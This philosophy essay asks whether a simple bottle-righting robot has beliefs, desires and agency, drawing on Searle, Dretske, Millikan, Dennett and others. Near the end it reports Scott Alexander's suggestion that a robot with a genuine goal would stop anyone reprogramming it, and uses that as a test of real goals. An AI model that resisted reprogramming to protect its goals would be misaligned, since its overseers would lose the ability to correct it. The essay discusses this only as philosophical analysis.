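Part of the case for scepticism is that nobody can say exactly what a creature without language believes. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, illustrates this with Fido, a dog that watches his master bury a meaty bone and then digs in the right place. The only plausible explanation available is that Fido wants the bone and believes it is there. Yet Fido does not know what bones do in a body, and nobody could explain to him how a real bone differs from a well-flavoured plastic one. We would hesitate to say that a person this ignorant had beliefs about bones. The robot understands even less than Fido, since it has no idea that bottles hold liquid.

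Carruthers (2004), in *On Being Simple Minded*, argues that a thought can be real even if nobody else could express it in a clause beginning with "that". Einstein, for example, may have had thoughts that no one else was able to think. An observer can also describe a thought from outside. We may not know how an ape conceives of termites, but we can say that she believes, of the termites in that mound, that they are there. Similarly, we can say that the robot believes, of the left-hand bottle, that it is down, whatever being down amounts to for the robot.

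The philosopher David Armstrong had made a similar proposal about dogs, and he expected animal psychologists to discover the exact contents of dogs' beliefs, though it might take generations. Stich replies that the difficulty comes from how people assign content to beliefs, so more research on dogs would not remove it. His explanation also applies to the robot, since inspecting it would not settle whether B is about fallen objects or wide ones. But uncertainty about what the robot believes doesn't show that it believes nothing.

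### What a simple mind needs

Carruthers argues that ants and bees have minds, and on his account a creature can have a mind without having the concept of belief. Perception must supply the creature with beliefs, and these must interact with its desires, in ways that depend on what both are about, to select one of the actions open to it. The beliefs and desires must also be real states inside the creature, distinct from one another, and each must have a structure that reflects its content and affects what the state does.

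The last requirement sets Carruthers apart from Dennett. An observer can successfully take the intentional stance towards even rigidly programmed behaviour, so Carruthers does not think this is enough for a mind. He also excludes creatures in which perception merely triggers and guides a fixed routine, even if the routine is a learned habit. A butterfly that lands neatly on a leaf to lay her eggs may be such a creature.

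An experiment with rats shows the kind of interaction Carruthers has in mind. The rats explored a maze and found food both in a small dark room and in a large white one. The next day, somewhere else, they got food in a large white room and a shock in a small dark one. Back in the maze a day later, they went straight to the white room. They had never received a shock in the maze, so they must have combined their memory of its layout with what they had learned about dark rooms. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues had a stricter requirement, that an animal must represent what its own actions cause. Carruthers thinks this excludes too much. The Tunisian desert ant finds its way home by keeping a running record of its directions and distances, which is neither a fixed routine nor a conditioned habit.

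Whether the upright robot meets these requirements depends on how the engineer builds it. In one version, the image of a fallen bottle directly starts a lifting routine, and the camera steers the arm until the bottle stands. This robot is like the butterfly. In another version, the robot keeps a list of the objects on the table, with separate entries for each one's kind, position and orientation, and stores its goal elsewhere. A planner reads both, using an object's orientation to decide whether to go to it and its position to decide where to go. The engineer can delete one object from the list without affecting the rest.

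The engineer can tell the two robots apart by trying to change the goal. If the engineer replaces "upright" with "on its side" in the second robot, it will use the same list to lay the bottles down. The first robot has no separate goal to replace, so the engineer would have to build a new routine. Because the specification contains only one goal, someone watching the two robots at their normal work might never notice the difference.

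The second robot plausibly meets Carruthers's requirements, although a programmer could write its list and planner in an afternoon. Some readers will conclude that the requirements are too weak. A critic could add others, such as a greater range of goals or the ability to learn, but neither would obviously require the robot to have beliefs about beliefs. Carruthers also reports Dennett's claim that only the inner speech of language users provides discrete, structured states. The second robot casts doubt on this claim because its list has such a structure and it has no inner speech.

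### Agents that are not persons

One can accept Davidson's conclusion about belief and still count simple creatures as agents. *Animal Agency* (Steward 2009) defends this position for many animals, drawing partly on research into how infants understand agency. György Gergely and his colleagues showed twelve-month-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over an obstacle to reach a large circle. After the researchers removed the obstacle, the infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight to the large one. They seemed to expect the small circle to pursue its goal efficiently, and they could expect this without ascribing beliefs to it. Steward infers that the idea of an agent is simpler than the idea of a believer and does not depend on it.

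She doubts that robots qualify, partly because they are bad at getting round obstacles, which makes it hard to tell what they are aiming at. That depends on the engineering, and it is easier to tell what a robot is aiming at if it goes round the cup to reach the bottle. Her other reason is that whatever controls a robot seems to need no subjective perspective. Requiring such a perspective means requiring something like consciousness, which is different from the ability to think about one's own beliefs.

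Pettit counts the upright robot and most animals as non-personal agents. In his view, only personal agents, such as adult human beings, can judge, reason and correct their own attitudes. His book *When Minds Converse* explains how conversation could have given human beings these abilities. O'Madagain (2026) writes in *Philip Pettit, When Minds Converse* that judging involves reflecting on whether the evidence supports a claim, and reasoning involves reflecting on whether one has good reasons for one's beliefs. The robot replaces B when a new scan contradicts it, but it never considers whether the first scan was good evidence.

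Pettit's story about judgement begins with people who can already make simple statements. One hunter says that the deer are in the valley and another says that they are on the mountain. To hunt together they have to settle the matter, so each comes under pressure to look for evidence and to assert only what it supports. Like Davidson, Pettit connects reflection on one's beliefs with language. But unlike Davidson, he treats reflection as an addition to belief, since the hunters have beliefs about the deer before they learn to question them.

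### Apes, children and conflicting evidence

An experiment by O'Madagain and his colleagues in 2022 bears on both philosophers' views. They gave three- and five-year-old children two successive pieces of evidence about where a marble was. In some trials the second piece contradicted the first, and the researchers tested whether the child would look again before choosing. Three-year-olds consistently did not, and relied on whatever they had seen last. In another version, the child saw one piece of evidence and a partner saw a conflicting piece. When the partner chose the other location, the child was significantly more likely to check again than a child who had faced the contradiction alone.

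The researchers gave great apes the same tasks and found the opposite pattern. When the evidence conflicted, apes reliably looked again before choosing, significantly more often than three-year-olds did. They were significantly less likely to recheck when a partner chose the other location, and largely ignored the disagreement.

The results for the apes bear most directly on Davidson's fourth premise, that grasping the possibility of error requires language. If an ape looks again because it realises that it may be wrong, the premise is false. O'Madagain thinks the children's results support Pettit's idea that disagreement prompts human beings to judge, but that the apes' results count against his suggestion that only creatures that converse can judge. An animal that hunts or forages would benefit from checking contradictory signs even if it never encountered another creature's opinion.

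Rechecking does not prove that an animal has beliefs about its beliefs, however. An upright robot built to scan again when its records disagree would do much of what the apes did without representing its beliefs. Stronger evidence would come from an animal that treats one source of information as unreliable and discounts what it learned from that source. O'Madagain cites a 2025 study by Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues in which chimpanzees abandoned beliefs after discovering that the evidence for them was faulty. A sufficiently elaborate rule could imitate this too, but it would need a state that tracks where a belief came from, which is closer to a thought about the belief.

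The three-year-olds are also a problem for the second premise, that a believer must grasp that it could be mistaken. They clearly have beliefs about the marble, yet they do not hesitate when what they have seen is plainly contradictory. Davidson could answer that they show this ability when a partner disagrees, so they have it but do not always use it. That answer defends the premise for children who talk and play with others, but it does not show that the premise holds for creatures that do neither.

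### Baker's first-person argument

Lynne Rudder Baker's "Why Computers Can't Act" (1981) makes a kind of self-awareness necessary for acting, and so for having intentions, whatever one thinks about beliefs. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, gives her argument in the following form, with the third premise strengthened to match her conclusion:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, it must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
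3. Machines cannot have such a perspective.
4. Therefore, machines cannot be agents.

Baker took the second premise from Hector-Neri Castañeda's account of intending, on which a person who intends to do something thinks, with endorsement, "I shall do it". No description can replace the "I", because Oedipus can demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he is the killer. Baker added that anyone who can think of himself in this way can also conceive of his thoughts as his own, which she called second-order consciousness. For the third premise, she argued that computers only transform their input according to rules, and that no amount of third-person information about oneself compels one to conclude "this is me". On her view, the upright robot could store its position, battery charge and serial number without knowing that any of this was about itself.

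Berkich sets aside the problem of machine consciousness and disputes the second premise. He prefers Davidson's account of intention, on which someone acts with an intention if a desire and a belief cause the action in the right way. On this account, the robot drives left to raise a bottle if it wants the bottle upright, believes that driving left will help, and drives left because of that desire and belief. The belief must concern the robot's own movement, but the robot need not think of itself as "I". For instance, it could measure every position from its own wheels and have no symbol for itself.

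He adds that Castañeda's account requires too much even of human beings. A caveman escaping from a sabre-toothed tiger would lose valuable seconds if he first had to think "I shall climb this tree." Baker herself later distinguished a rudimentary first-person perspective, which dogs and infants have, from the robust one that persons have. A dog that wants a bone and digs where it is buried reasons from its own point of view without any concept of itself. Baker came to call such creatures minimal agents, and Berkich suggests extending the idea to machines.

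Berkich also thinks that Baker had too narrow a view of programming. He compares programming, as Baker saw it, to cutting a route into a plastic disk for a toy car to follow, so that everything guiding the car comes from whoever cut the disk. Mission control told the rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers mapped the Martian ground themselves and chose their routes by comparing slopes and obstacles. The upright robot likewise learns where the bottle is from its scan, not from its designer.

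Berkich admits that a rover's intentions would be of the crudest sort, and that someone still has to show that a machine can have beliefs and desires. His reply therefore needs an answer to Davidson's argument about the concept of belief. If that argument fails, as the evidence from young children suggests, Baker's early argument gives no separate reason to deny that the robot has simple intentions.

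### Responsibility and moral status

Suppose that first-order states are enough for belief and desire. Nothing follows about blame. If the upright robot knocks a bottle onto a visitor's foot, it has done so in pursuit of a goal, but List holds that the minimal agency of a simple robot or an animal does not make it responsible for harm. He sets three conditions for responsibility:

- The agent can judge its options to be right or wrong and respond to those judgements.
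- It has the information it needs to make them, or reasonable access to that information.
- It has the control needed to choose between its options.

The robot fails the first condition because it registers where the bottle is but has no view about whether it ought to move the bottle. If a designer added a rule against lifting bottles near people's feet, the robot would cause fewer injuries, but nobody could ask it to justify what it did or change its conduct by giving it a reason. Pettit calls agents "conversable" if people can reason with them in this way. The designer, owner or operator may bear responsibility, which for List depends on the part each played.

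Whether the robot has moral status, meaning that it matters itself and could be wronged, is a separate question. List requires consciousness, or at least the potential for it, where being conscious means there is something it is like to be the entity. He thinks an agent could meet all his conditions for responsibility and still lack moral status, as he believes companies do. He also thinks a newborn baby has moral status before it can be responsible for anything. Adding second-order beliefs to the robot would therefore not make it matter morally. List thinks consciousness occurs only in systems that integrate information as intensively as a mammal's cortex, and that conventional computers do not integrate it that intensively.

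List argues that moral status depends on consciousness partly because of the results this condition gives. It includes all human beings, leaves room for animals, and excludes companies and the AI systems of his day. Someone who did not already share those verdicts would have less reason to accept it. List acknowledges that if moral status were based on agency, agents with similar capacities would have similar status whether they were made of cells, circuits or people. A robot whose one desire is to keep bottles upright might then have some slight claim on us, because switching it off while a bottle lay on its side would leave that desire unfulfilled. On List's own view, the robot would lose nothing that matters for its own sake.

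## Whether a designed state can have a meaning of its own

One objection to the robot's having beliefs is that state B has only the meaning its designer gave it. A pin on a wall map stands for a warehouse only because someone decided that it should, and if the company closes the warehouse, the same pin can stand for a shop. Similarly, the designer needed something to stand for a fallen bottle, chose a pattern of voltages and wrote "bottle down" beside it in the notes. According to the objection, B is therefore about bottles to the designer and anyone who reads the notes, but not to the robot. Giving the robot more sensors, or beliefs about its beliefs, would not answer the objection, because the designer would have assigned the meanings of those states too.

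### Original, derived and as-if intentionality

John Searle gave the objection its best-known form. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room, following English rules for manipulating Chinese characters so well that people outside thought a Chinese speaker was answering them. Since he would still understand no Chinese, he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Some critics replied that a computer would understand if it controlled a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answered that he could do the same work inside the robot's head. Some of the characters he received would come from the camera, and some he sent out would move the limbs, but he would not know this.

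Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, summarises Searle's conclusion that a program gives a computer intentional states only in a metaphorical sense, derived from the intentionality of its users. Allen adds that the argument depends on a notion of "understanding" that is not entirely clear. That notion matters for the upright robot because someone can say that the robot believes a bottle is down without claiming that it understands bottles as a Chinese speaker understands Chinese.

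In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle used thirst to distinguish three cases. A person who has drunk nothing all day is thirsty and wants water. This is intrinsic intentionality, which other philosophers call original. The French sentence "J'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty", but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. Someone who says a dry lawn is thirsty describes it as if it wanted water, although it wants nothing. Searle denied that this as-if intentionality is a kind of intentionality. If it were, he argued, everything would have a mind, because even water running downhill behaves as if it were looking for the easiest route.

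On Searle's view, a light on the robot's back that means "bottle down" has its meaning only because people give it one, as a French sentence does. He would treat "the robot wants the bottle upright" as a figure of speech, like "my lawn is thirsty."

Searle also tied original intentionality to consciousness. He said that a sleeping person still believes that Paris is in France because the belief is the kind of state that could become conscious. He did not count a state as mental if it could not become conscious even in principle. His reason was that an intentional state presents its object in a particular way. Someone can want water without wanting H₂O, though they are the same substance, and Searle thought that no facts about behaviour or nerve cells could settle which of these a person wants. The same problem arises for the robot, since B could be about fallen objects or merely wide ones.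 But Searle still needs to explain how consciousness settles the matter, since fully conscious people can have thoughts whose exact content is unclear.

### Meaning that explains behaviour

Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that the machines of his day lacked original intentionality, but his argument concerned causes. A soprano's high note can shatter a glass, and the glass would break even if the word she sang meant something else or nothing. Dretske worried that the meaning of any inner state might likewise make no difference to what the state causes, in which case nobody would ever do anything because of what they believe. *It Is What You Think* quotes his description of the prevailing view among materialists, that a state's meaning does not help to explain what the state does.

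In "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999), Dretske held that an agent must have thoughts and produce movements, and that "the thinking must explain the doing" (quoted in Bauer, *Normativity without Artifice*, 2007).

To show how meaning could do this, Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. A fallen bottle is a triggering cause: it produces B, which starts the lifting motors. A structuring cause explains why B is connected to those motors rather than to an alarm or to nothing. In the fixed robot, the designer made the connection because she knew that B occurs when a bottle is down and wanted the robot to raise fallen bottles. Her belief about B explains the connection, since she would have wired B to the motors even if that belief had been false.

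Dretske treated plants in a similar way, with evolution in the designer's place. The flowers of the scarlet gilia change colour at the height of summer. Botanists had said that the plant does this "in order to" attract pollinators, but Dretske objected that it would change colour whether or not the change attracted any. He did not think that natural selection supplied the missing purpose either, and he relied on the philosopher Elliott Sober's point about what selection explains. If a shop sends back every robot that cannot lift a bottle, its policy explains why all the robots on its shelves can lift bottles, but not how any one of them came to have that ability. Explaining that would require looking at how that robot was built.

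### A robot that learned to raise bottles

Dretske thought that learning could give a state's meaning the explanatory role it lacks in a fixed machine. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's conditions for an output to be an action. For the robot, they are:

1. B correlates with fallen bottles.
2. The robot learns to make lifting movements when it is in B.
3. It learns this partly because B correlates with fallen bottles.

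Imagine a second robot with the same body as the first but no connection between its scans and its arm. It moves at random at first and receives a reward signal whenever a fallen bottle ends up standing. Lifting often brings a reward when the robot is in B and never when it is not, so the robot gradually comes to lift only when it is in B. B's correlation with fallen bottles has produced the connection between B and lifting without anyone having to know about the correlation. The engineer may not even know which of the robot's many inner states is B. The learning robot is therefore much less like the pin on the map, whose meaning depends on someone having assigned it.

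After a month, the two robots might behave identically, yet Dretske's account allows only the second to believe that a bottle is down. Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning, when evolution or design could produce the same one. One reply is that thermostats and plants would otherwise count as agents, but Butlin finds this unsatisfying. He thinks one could add that an agent must have some independence from what its designers knew. Dretske held that beliefs and desires explain behaviour that an individual has acquired during its life, and he accepted that this rules out innate beliefs. On his view, a newly hatched cuckoo that rolls the other eggs out of the nest has no belief about them.

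Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between the period in which a state acquires its meaning and the period in which it can be mistaken. Suppose that during the robot's training a shallow bowl sometimes sets off B. If the bowls help give B its meaning, B might mean "fallen bottle or bowl", and the robot is not mistaken when it tries to lift a bowl. If B's responses to bowls are errors, something other than the training must make them errors. One could say that the reward does, since only standing bottles produce it, but the designer chose the reward.

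Copying the trained robot's memory into a new robot raises a different problem. The new robot has all the same states and connections but has learned nothing. Butlin discusses a related case, a "mimic" that engineers train on examples of a learning system's behavior in each situation until it behaves the same way. He denies that the mimic is an agent, because its own training did not take into account the consequences of its outputs. The new robot is harder to dismiss, because the first robot's learning explains why the new one has the connection between B and lifting.

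The best-known version of this problem is Swampman, an exact replica of a living person that forms by chance in a swamp. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* names Dretske, Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Karen Neander as targets of the objection, because their theories make content depend on a history, which Swampman lacks. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has a reason to judge the fixed robot, too, by its present organisation.

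### Learning what an action leads to

Butlin thinks that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to assign pictures to 1,000 categories. During training, an inner pattern comes to cause the output "panda" because it correlates with pictures of pandas. AlexNet therefore meets the conditions, but it pursues no goal. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training never rewards it for affecting what comes next.

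Butlin therefore requires a learning process that is sensitive to what an output makes possible later. Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, works this way. The robot keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward it can expect after each action in each situation. After every action, it moves the estimate some way in the direction of the error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward it has just received, Q(s, a) is its old estimate for the action it took, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards.

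Suppose a cup stands in front of a fallen bottle, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for raising the bottle but none for moving the cup. It has already learned to value raising the bottle at 1 when the way is clear, its estimate for moving the cup is 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. After it moves the cup, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The estimate for moving the cup rises even though the move brought no reward, and the robot comes to move cups because doing so lets it reach bottles.

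Many possible robots fall between the fixed one and this one. An engineer might train the camera system on labelled pictures of fallen bottles and then program the lifting by hand. That robot has learned to recognise fallen bottles, but its learning has given it no goal. The planning robot described earlier, which keeps a list of objects and works out its own routes, would not be an agent on Butlin's account if its designer had supplied everything the planner uses. He says such planners have little autonomy. A robot that stopped learning after a period of Q-learning would still be an agent, because its past learning would explain what it does now.

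Even the learning robot did not choose its reward. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency partly because they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives, though they do not rule out agency in future systems. The robot's objective is rigid, but a bird that learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good did not choose to like the taste either. A critic who disqualifies the robot because its goal was set from outside has to explain why the bird still qualifies when evolution set its tastes.

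### Content from function

Ruth Millikan's account, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), does not require individual learning. A heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping blood. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has this function, which is why we can say that it is failing. Millikan extends the idea to inner states by looking at the parts of the system that use them. A state is about the condition that must hold for the part that uses it to do its job in the normal way.

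On her approach, a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake. The signal from its eye occurs whenever something small and dark moves past, but it is about food, because earlier frogs benefited from snapping only when the thing was food. If the signal meant only "small dark moving thing", the frog would have made no mistake. Her approach also implies that the robot's B is about a fallen object, even when a shadow sets it off, because the lifting routine that uses B can do its job only if an object is lying down.

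This assumes that the lifting routine has a function, even though the robot has no evolved ancestors. Millikan allows that artefacts can get functions from their makers' intentions. Some philosophers think only artefacts have real functions. Bauer reports Paul Sheldon Davies's view that design requires a designer, so intentions determine what artefacts are for, but nothing does this for natural systems. On that view, there would be more reason to attribute a function to a robot's gripper than to an eagle's claw. Bauer defends natural functions, but he admits that evolutionary history alone does not obviously supply a standard of success. Organisms that leave descendants have not died out, but it takes a further argument to show that they have succeeded at anything.

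Natural selection can favour a trait only for something the trait has actually done, whereas a designer can intend a device to do what no device has done or ever will. Bauer's example is the launching apparatus that Samuel Langley built to give his flying machine its initial lift. That was its purpose, although the laws of physics prevented it from working. The first upright robot would likewise get its function from its designer's intention alone.

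The difference shrinks once the robot has a history of selection, even if people did the selecting. If the engineer tried forty grippers and kept the one that lifted bottles, or if the manufacturer kept making this model because it raises bottles, then what the device does explains why it is still there. A fixed robot of a well-established model could have states whose functions don't depend only on what someone wrote in the notes.

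Having a function is not the same as having a desire. The heart has a function, as Butlin points out, but it is not an agent. Millikan's account may explain how B can be correct or mistaken without showing that the robot as a whole wants anything.

### Unity of purpose

Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that theories of agency based on real inner representations have left out a requirement that an agent's goals fit together. An observer who attributes goals on the basis of behaviour alone, as Dennett does, can find a pattern only if the behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of a reasonably consistent set of goals. A theory that looks for representations inside the machine has no such requirement, because each state can have its content separately, even if the system works against itself.

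Shea gives the example of someone at a buffet who wants both food and the respect of friends. To get much of either, the person has to weigh the two goals in a fairly stable way, so that one action does not undo what the last one achieved. People are often incoherent in this sense, and Shea does not require perfect consistency. He treats the mechanisms that produce coherence as one dimension along which a system can be more or less of an agent.

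Having only one goal does not guarantee that the upright robot will act with unity of purpose. Suppose that two bottles fall, one at each end of the table, and that the robot always heads for whichever it scanned last. Its scans alternate, so it keeps turning from one bottle to the other and raises neither. B is accurate each time, and D does not change. A rule that made the robot finish with one bottle before starting on another would solve the problem.

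Charging makes the difficulty more serious. If the robot goes to its charger when the battery falls to 20 per cent and leaves at 21 per cent, it could spend the day driving between charger and table without lifting anything. A better robot would compare the charge it needs with the work left to do. Shea expects systems to need more of these mechanisms as their ways of pursuing goals become more complex, and the upright robot is simple enough to manage with very few.

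Unity of purpose helps with the difficulty about the heart. If the robot's parts work together on a stable aim, there is more reason to say that the robot wants the bottle upright, rather than only that the scanner, wheels and gripper each have a function. But unity of purpose does not answer the objection about the pin, because a designer can install a rule for finishing one bottle at a time as easily as she can install B.

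### The vending machine in Panama

Dennett answers the objection by arguing that human thoughts depend on function and history in the same way. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), he describes a soft-drink machine built to accept US quarters. A genuine quarter puts the machine into a state he calls Q, and so do certain worthless metal discs. Nothing in the machinery distinguishes quarters from these discs, so entering Q in response to a disc counts as a mistake only because the machine's makers and users want it to detect quarters.

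Someone then moves the machine to Panama. For some years, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines could not tell the two apart. A quarter-balboa puts the machine into the same physical state as a US quarter does, but in Panama that counts as a correct acceptance, and a US quarter counts as a fake. Dennett, following Millikan, thinks this change in meaning depends on selection. If the local drinks company chose the machine because it could detect balboas, its first acceptance of one is correct. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though later ones will mean "balboa" once people start using it for that purpose.

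The upright robot could change in the same way if its owner sold it to a bowling alley that wanted fallen pins set upright. B would then be about pins, although nothing inside the robot had changed. The original designer's intention would not settle what B is about either. Dennett points out that someone may set out to make a pocket watch and produce a useless watch that is an excellent paperweight.

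Searle, Fodor and Dretske could accept all this about vending machines, since they thought that such machines have only derived intentionality. Dennett therefore imagines a much more capable artefact, a robot built by a person who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and needs it to carry her sleeping body until 2401. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, make plans and bargain with other robots, and it may form projects that harm her. According to the doctrine of original intentionality, it still has no real beliefs, because its purpose came from her. But Richard Dawkins had described living things as "survival machines" that natural selection has built for the benefit of their genes. Dennett argues that if a robot's states have only derived meaning because it was built to serve interests other than its own, then so do human thoughts.

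### What a defender of original intentionality can answer

One answer is that natural selection, unlike the sleeper, who had thoughts about her robot, has no thoughts and so no meanings to pass on. It may have caused human beings to have intentional states that do not derive their meaning from it the way a French sentence derives its meaning from French speakers. Searle, who compared intentionality to biological processes such as digestion, could say that brains produce it, however brains came to exist.

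This is a good objection to Dennett's use of the word "derived", but it helps the critic of robots less than it seems to. If a process that means nothing can produce creatures whose states have original meaning, then being made for a purpose does not obviously prevent a robot's states from having it too. Searle allowed that people could build a thinking machine if they reproduced the relevant causal powers of the brain, but he denied that running a program could be enough. His case against the upright robot therefore has to rest on programs and consciousness, and its having a designer adds little.

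The other answer draws on Dennett's view that when a state's function is unclear, no deeper fact settles what the state means, in people or in machines. He imagines a tribe with a word, "glug", for the explosive gas in their marshes. The only such gas they have met is methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, which belongs to the same broad family of gases, and they call it glug. They are wrong if the word means methane and right if it means any gas of that family. Nothing in their past use favours either meaning, and Dennett concludes that the question has no answer.

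Defenders find this hard to accept when they turn to their own thoughts. Saul Kripke, discussing a similar puzzle about arithmetic, thought it bizarre to suggest that he doesn't know directly that he means addition by "plus". Dennett thinks this confidence is the mistake that needs explaining. Tyler Burge agreed that what a person thinks depends on their surroundings and history, but held that there is still a definite fact about what they think. Burge's position shows a weak point in Dennett's argument. Whether a banknote is genuine, for example, depends entirely on its history and on institutions outside it, yet there is usually a definite answer.

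Dennett therefore needs cases like the marsh gas, in which history and use fit two meanings equally well. A defender can concede that the villagers' belief about glug is indefinite and still insist that a thirsty person definitely wants a drink. The robot's states could likewise be definite in some cases and indefinite in others. When a bottle falls, the robot's design, daily use and past successes all support the reading that B is about a fallen object. When a shallow bowl produces B for the first time, they may not support any one reading.

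## What a specification leaves open

The robot's specification is a partial function on the set of situations the robot can meet, which means that it assigns a required behaviour to some situations and none to others. It requires the robot to go to a fallen bottle in the middle of the table and raise it, but it assigns no behaviour for the shallow bowl. The program is a total function on the same set because it produces some behaviour in every situation, including when the robot meets the bowl.

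A program meets the specification if it produces the required behaviour in every situation the specification covers. A completion is a total function that agrees with the specification in those situations and also assigns a behaviour to each gap, meaning each situation the specification doesn't cover. There are usually many completions. If the robot can meet five gaps and has four possible behaviours in each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024. Any program that meets the specification behaves as exactly one completion describes, but the specification gives no reason to choose that one over the other 1,023.

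An observer can easily miss a gap in the specification because the robot gives no sign when it reaches one. If the robot stands still in front of the bowl, it looks as obedient as it does among upright bottles, but its program may just have found no matching outline.

### Errors and bad conditions

Suppose the robot leaves an object on the table. If the room was dark, the robot was outside its operating conditions, so the failure is excusable. If the light was good, the battery full and the object an ordinary bottle, the robot made an error, because the second line required it to raise the bottle. If the object was a bowl, the robot broke no requirement. Its owner may wish it had behaved differently, but she has no grounds in the specification for calling this a malfunction.

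Philosophers of computing discuss a similar distinction between a machine that lacks what it needs to work and one that works wrongly. Tucker (2018), in *Miscomputation*, points out that a system with a broken battery may fail to compute what it should without miscomputing. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, denies that miscomputation is a distinct kind of malfunction and recognises only hardware problems and programming errors. In the upright robot, these might be a bent gripper and a wrong number in the formula for measuring bottles. On either view, judging that a machine went wrong requires knowing what it should have done, and the specification doesn't provide that information where it has a gap.

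The boundary between a gap in the specification and a bad operating condition can be vague. Steam from a kettle might fog the camera, but the fourth line mentions only light and charge. The designer could reasonably say that she took clear air for granted, since the camera can't see through steam. She couldn't say the same about the bowl, because the camera can see it clearly.

### Five gaps on one table

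When the robot pushes at the bowl, its belief and desire are both unclear, because two different combinations predict the same movement. The robot may have the expected desire but mistake the bowl for a fallen cup, or it may have an accurate belief about the bowl but want everything on the table to be taller than it is wide.

A bottle at the edge of the table creates a conflict between aims. Pettit's robot knocks such a bottle to the floor by accident. Suppose instead that its scan registers the edge and its planner calculates that any lift will push the bottle off. The robot then cannot achieve the result that the second line requires. The designer presumably also wanted bottles to stay on the table, but she never wrote that down or said which aim mattered more. In this case it is clear what the robot believes, but not what it desires. If it leaves the bottle alone, it may want to avoid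 a breakage more than it wants the bottle upright, or its program may simply abandon any lift it predicts will fail.

Ties are usually less serious. If two bottles fall at equal distances to the robot's left and right, the second line doesn't specify which to raise first. The robot's beliefs and its desire that both bottles stand are clear, but its preference about the order is not. If it always goes left because its scan starts there, a visitor might wrongly conclude that it prefers bottles on the left. A designer can avoid this gap by writing "in either order", which permits both behaviours. If the designer never thought about ties, the gap matters when the program looks for a single nearest bottle, finds none and stays where it is.

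Now someone stands a card showing a life-size photograph of a fallen bottle at the back of the table. To the robot's one camera, the card looks exactly like a fallen bottle. The specification covers both situations, since the robot should raise a fallen bottle and should stay still if every object, including the card, is standing. But the program can respond only to sensor readings and memory. If these are the same in both situations, the robot will behave the same way, so no program for this camera can meet both requirements. The specification leaves open what the robot should do when it gets this reading, because the designer never said whether missing a bottle is worse than making a wasted trip to a picture. The robot's desire is as clear as before, but it is now unclear what its belief B is about. B is false if it is about fallen bottles, but true if it is about whatever looks like a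 fallen bottle to the camera.

The last case is a wine bottle that the owner has laid on its side to keep the cork moist. The second line applies as worded, so the robot stands the bottle up. The only gap is that the designer was thinking of fallen bottles and never considered one laid down deliberately. The robot correctly registers a bottle on its side, so its belief is clear, but its desire may not be. If the program gives the desire its content, the robot wants every bottle upright, including this one. If the designer's purpose of undoing accidents does, it is doubtful that the robot wants this bottle upright. A person could consider what the owner wanted, but that takes a belief about someone's desire, which a first-order robot lacks.

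### The blue-minimising robot

Scott Alexander's thought experiment *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) uses unexpected situations to argue that a robot never had the goal that observers attributed to it. The robot has a camera and a laser on a turret. It moves forward, sweeps the camera round and computes the average colour of the pixels. Whenever the blue component passes a threshold, the robot stops and fires at the blue area. An observer would say its goal is to rid the world of blue objects. Perhaps it is a surgical robot that destroys cancer cells marked with blue dye, or a weapon against terrorists in blue uniforms.

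Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that produces a blue hologram five metres in front of it. Every time the robot enters the room, it fires through the hologram and ignores the projector, which a machine trying to reduce the amount of blue would destroy. Next he fits a colour-inverting lens over the robot's camera, so that yellow things look blue. The robot doesn't resist the lens or adjust to it, and from then on it shoots at yellow things.

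One could still attribute a goal to the robot by adding clauses, for instance that it minimises whatever currently looks blue to it, except holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, which means choosing a formula that fits the existing data so closely that it can't predict new cases. He concludes that the robot minimises nothing and merely executes its program. The goal of destroying blue things belonged to its builders. In his story, adding a side module with human-level intelligence makes no difference, because the module can learn what a hologram is but the laser still follows the old code.

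A lens that rotated the picture ninety degrees would have a similar effect on the upright robot. Standing bottles would look fallen, so the robot would tip each one until it looked upright, leaving it on its side. One can describe this robot as still wanting bottles upright but having false beliefs about which ones are. The description isn't overfitted, because it also predicts what the robot will do if someone removes the lens, or if the robot has a gripper that can feel which way up a bottle is. This defence is weaker for Alexander's robot, which has only one sense and never checks whether a shot has worked.

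In the comments on Alexander's post, one reader replied that the blue robot is a control system and has a goal in the same way a thermostat does. It controls the number of blue objects, its target is zero, and firing the laser brings that number closer to zero. Blue objects that are immune to lasers would be a disturbance the system cannot overcome, but it would still be a control system. Alexander answered that a real goal persists when the context changes. A robot that genuinely had the goal of killing terrorists would stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, because the change would leave more terrorists alive. The blue robot would do nothing to protect its program. He eventually granted that the robot has goals by the reader's definition, although they depend on context and the robot does not reflect on them.

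That concession matters for the upright robot, since nobody claims that a first-order system reflects on its goals. Protecting a goal from hackers is also a demanding test, because a creature has to foresee the results of a change to itself. Many animals that want food presumably cannot do that.

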